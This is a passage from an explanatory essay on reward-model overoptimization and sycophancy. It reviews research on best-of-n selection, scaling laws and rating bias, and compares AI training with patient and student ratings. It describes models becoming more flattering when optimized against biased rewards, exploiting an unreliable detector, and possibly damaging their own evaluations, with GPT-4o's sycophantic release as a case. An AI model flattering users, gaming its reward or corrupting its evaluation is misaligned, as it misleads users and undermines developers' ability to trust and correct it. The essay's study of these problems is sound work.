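Picking the top-rated answer from more candidates always improves quality when the rating errors are ordinary, though by less each time. If the errors are glitches, meaning rare and very large, it helps only until the sample is likely to contain one. After that, the top-rated answer is the one with the biggest glitch, and its quality is average. It is worse than average only when worse answers get higher ratings.

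*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves more general versions of these results. If errors are unrelated to quality and very large ones are extremely rare, stronger selection keeps improving quality. If the errors are instead heavy-tailed, meaning extreme ones are much more common than on a bell curve, the gain eventually disappears, but quality doesn't fall below where it started.

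They then examined two public reward models, one of them Starling's. The Starling model's scores for 16,000 short chatbot-written texts roughly followed a bell curve, and a search for text with extreme scores found nothing dramatic. This suggests that the errors aren't heavy-tailed, though the search could cover only a tiny fraction of possible texts.

Yet optimizing for a rating can lower quality. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), Gao, Schulman and Hilton used a fixed reward model in place of human judges and trained other reward models to imitate it. As they optimized answers harder for an imitation's score, the score from the original first rose and then fell. This happened both with reinforcement learning and when they picked the answer the imitation rated highest out of many. Kwa and colleagues suspect that the imitation's errors were related to quality, so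 that the answers it overrated most also tended to be bad.

Too little data can limit the gain as well. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, had a large reward model make up to 300,000 comparisons between answers, and trained smaller models on its choices. They found that the improvement was roughly proportional to

√(the smaller of ln *M* and *K*)

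where *M* is the number of comparisons and *K* measures how far training may move the model from its starting point. This formula accounted for 97 to 99% of the variation in their results. Going from a thousand comparisons to a million doubles ln *M*, so it raises the largest possible gain by only about 41%. Letting *K* grow well beyond ln *M* risks overoptimizing.

Aouad and colleagues conclude that optimizing a reward is surprisingly similar to choosing among random draws from a bell curve using noisy comparisons. That is the benign case in the table. But in their experiment, the same large model supplied the comparisons and defined quality, so they tested the effect of scarce or noisy ratings but not of raters who can't see part of the quality.

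Averaging more ratings can reduce random errors. If a single rating has a correlation of 0.4 with quality and different raters' errors are independent, the average of ten ratings has a correlation of 0.81. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma et al., 2023) suggested combining the preferences of more people for a similar reason. But averaging doesn't remove a mistake that all the raters share.

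Shared mistakes make selection harmful in Shapira and colleagues' experiments. On questions where the reward model favoured agreement, picking the highest-scoring of many answers made sycophancy more common, and the effect grew with the number of answers. On the other questions, picking answers this way made sycophancy less common.

These effects can cancel out in the average. Suppose a model agrees with users' mistakes 20% of the time, and training multiplies an answer's odds by *e* (about 2.7) for each extra point of reward. The model will then agree 40% of the time where agreeing earns one point more than correcting, and 8% of the time where it earns one point less. If the reward favours agreement on 35% of questions, the overall rate stays at about 20%, and a developer who tracked only that rate would miss that the model now agrees with mistakes twice as often on about a third of questions.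 If training were twice as strong, multiplying the odds by *e*² (about 7.4) per point, the two rates would be 65% and 3%, and the overall rate would rise to 25%.

AI training can resemble choosing among answers or a worker learning to please. Picking a version to release after an A/B test, or picking the top scorer on a leaderboard, is only choosing. Preference training starts as choosing too, because it makes some of the model's existing answers more likely. But it then repeats the process on the new answers, so a rare habit can become more common, as saying goodbye did in Meta's chatbot. By that point the model was producing what the reward model scored highly, much like the worker in the ten-hour example who moved hours into small talk.

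### Where AI differs from doctors and teachers

Several differences make the problem worse for AI. One is that a model is optimized much more heavily than a person. A lecturer who gets two sets of student evaluations a year will see 60 sets in a 30-year career, whereas Aouad and colleagues generated 600,000 answers for one academic experiment. A slight bias in the ratings therefore has many more chances to affect a model than to affect a lecturer.

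A doctor may refuse to prescribe an antibiotic because it would be wrong, or because a medical board could take away their licence. A model has no licence to lose, and although it may have learned to follow professional standards in training, more training can make it follow them less closely.

Mistakes also spread further with AI. Telemedicine doctors varied widely in how often they prescribed antibiotics, so a patient who saw a doctor who overprescribed could try another. Chatbot users mostly get the same model, so when OpenAI released its flattering version of GPT-4o, the flaw reached them within days.

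A model is much easier to test than a doctor or lecturer because it can be given thousands of test messages. Bhattacharjee and colleagues wrote 3,298 messages designed to tempt a model into agreeing when it shouldn't, covering 210 combinations of subject, tactic and circumstances, and tried them on 14 models. An automated grader marked the answers, and in checks it agreed with human judgments about 92% of the time.

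In these tests, each message was supposed to use a particular tactic, such as flattery or hostility, but two independent AI judges agreed that it was the main tactic in only 23% of a sample. A test that ends after one answer also can't show whether the advice helped someone a year later. Long-term benefit is as hard to measure for a chatbot as for a calculus teacher.

Developers can also undo mistakes quickly. OpenAI restored the previous version of GPT-4o in about a day. Medicare removed the pain questions from its payment formula 15 months after proposing to do so, and doctors used to prescribing more opioids would have needed time to change their habits.

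Developers can also inspect and edit the reward itself. Wang and Huang point out that a developer can calculate how strongly a reward model responds to each aspect of quality before release, although someone still has to decide how much each aspect should count. Shapira and colleagues worked out the smallest penalty that would stop training from increasing sycophancy. In the example above, where agreeing with a mistake earns one point too many, the penalty is one point. Applying it requires a program that reliably detects when an answer endorses a false belief, and a model trained against an unreliable detector may learn to exploit its errors. Papadatos and Freedman got a similar penalty to work in experiments, but Shapira and colleagues didn't test theirs.

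Finally, a car salesperson with a bonus to protect has a reason to enter a false address for an unhappy customer and to resist any change to the survey. A chatbot has no bonus, so this obstacle doesn't arise when a developer drops a rating signal. The companies do have a stake in ratings, though, since popular models and high leaderboard scores bring in money and prestige.

Wang and Huang conjecture that sufficiently capable AI systems would go beyond exploiting gaps in an evaluation and damage the evaluation itself, which would remove this advantage. They support this with only a partial analysis.

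### Are these just the cases that went wrong?

A sceptic could object that people write about ratings when they cause trouble, so a collection of such cases will make ratings look worse than they are. Suppose 1,000 organisations reward high ratings and this does harm in 5% of them. Those 50 failures are more than enough to fill a book, which would look much the same if the share were 50%.

The objection is right that nobody knows how often rewarding approval makes a service worse, and we can't work it out from the human cases. But in several of them the feared harm didn't appear. Medicare's payments had little effect on hospitals' ratings, emergency patients in Maryland stayed satisfied when doctors prescribed fewer opioids, and publishing ratings in Utah seems to have improved care. The differences between these cases and the bad ones are still useful for judging AI, even without a failure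 rate. In Utah, for example, the easiest way to please patients also helped them.

The AI evidence has the same selection problem, but to varying degrees. GPT-4o's update became famous because it failed. Meta's researchers presented their experiment with hearts as a success, so they had no reason to pick it for its side effects. Shapira and colleagues used standard sets of questions but added a mistaken user to each one. Their figure of 30 to 40% therefore applies to conversations where the user is wrong, and is little evidence of how often users are wrong.

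### Are ratings better than no feedback?

Another objection is that a flawed rating is better than none. Even if ratings correlate with quality at only 0.4, a developer can use them to select an answer a full standard deviation better than average, while choosing at random gains nothing. Shapira and colleagues' results also support this objection, since optimizing against the reward models made answers more truthful on most of their questions.

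This is a strong argument against abandoning ratings. It doesn't help a developer decide how much to rely on them, because the alternative to ratings is seldom no feedback. Even the version of Meta's chatbot trained without hearts learned from hired annotators' judgments. In the other two versions, tripling the weight on hearts roughly tripled the gain in hearts but quadrupled the loss in helpfulness.
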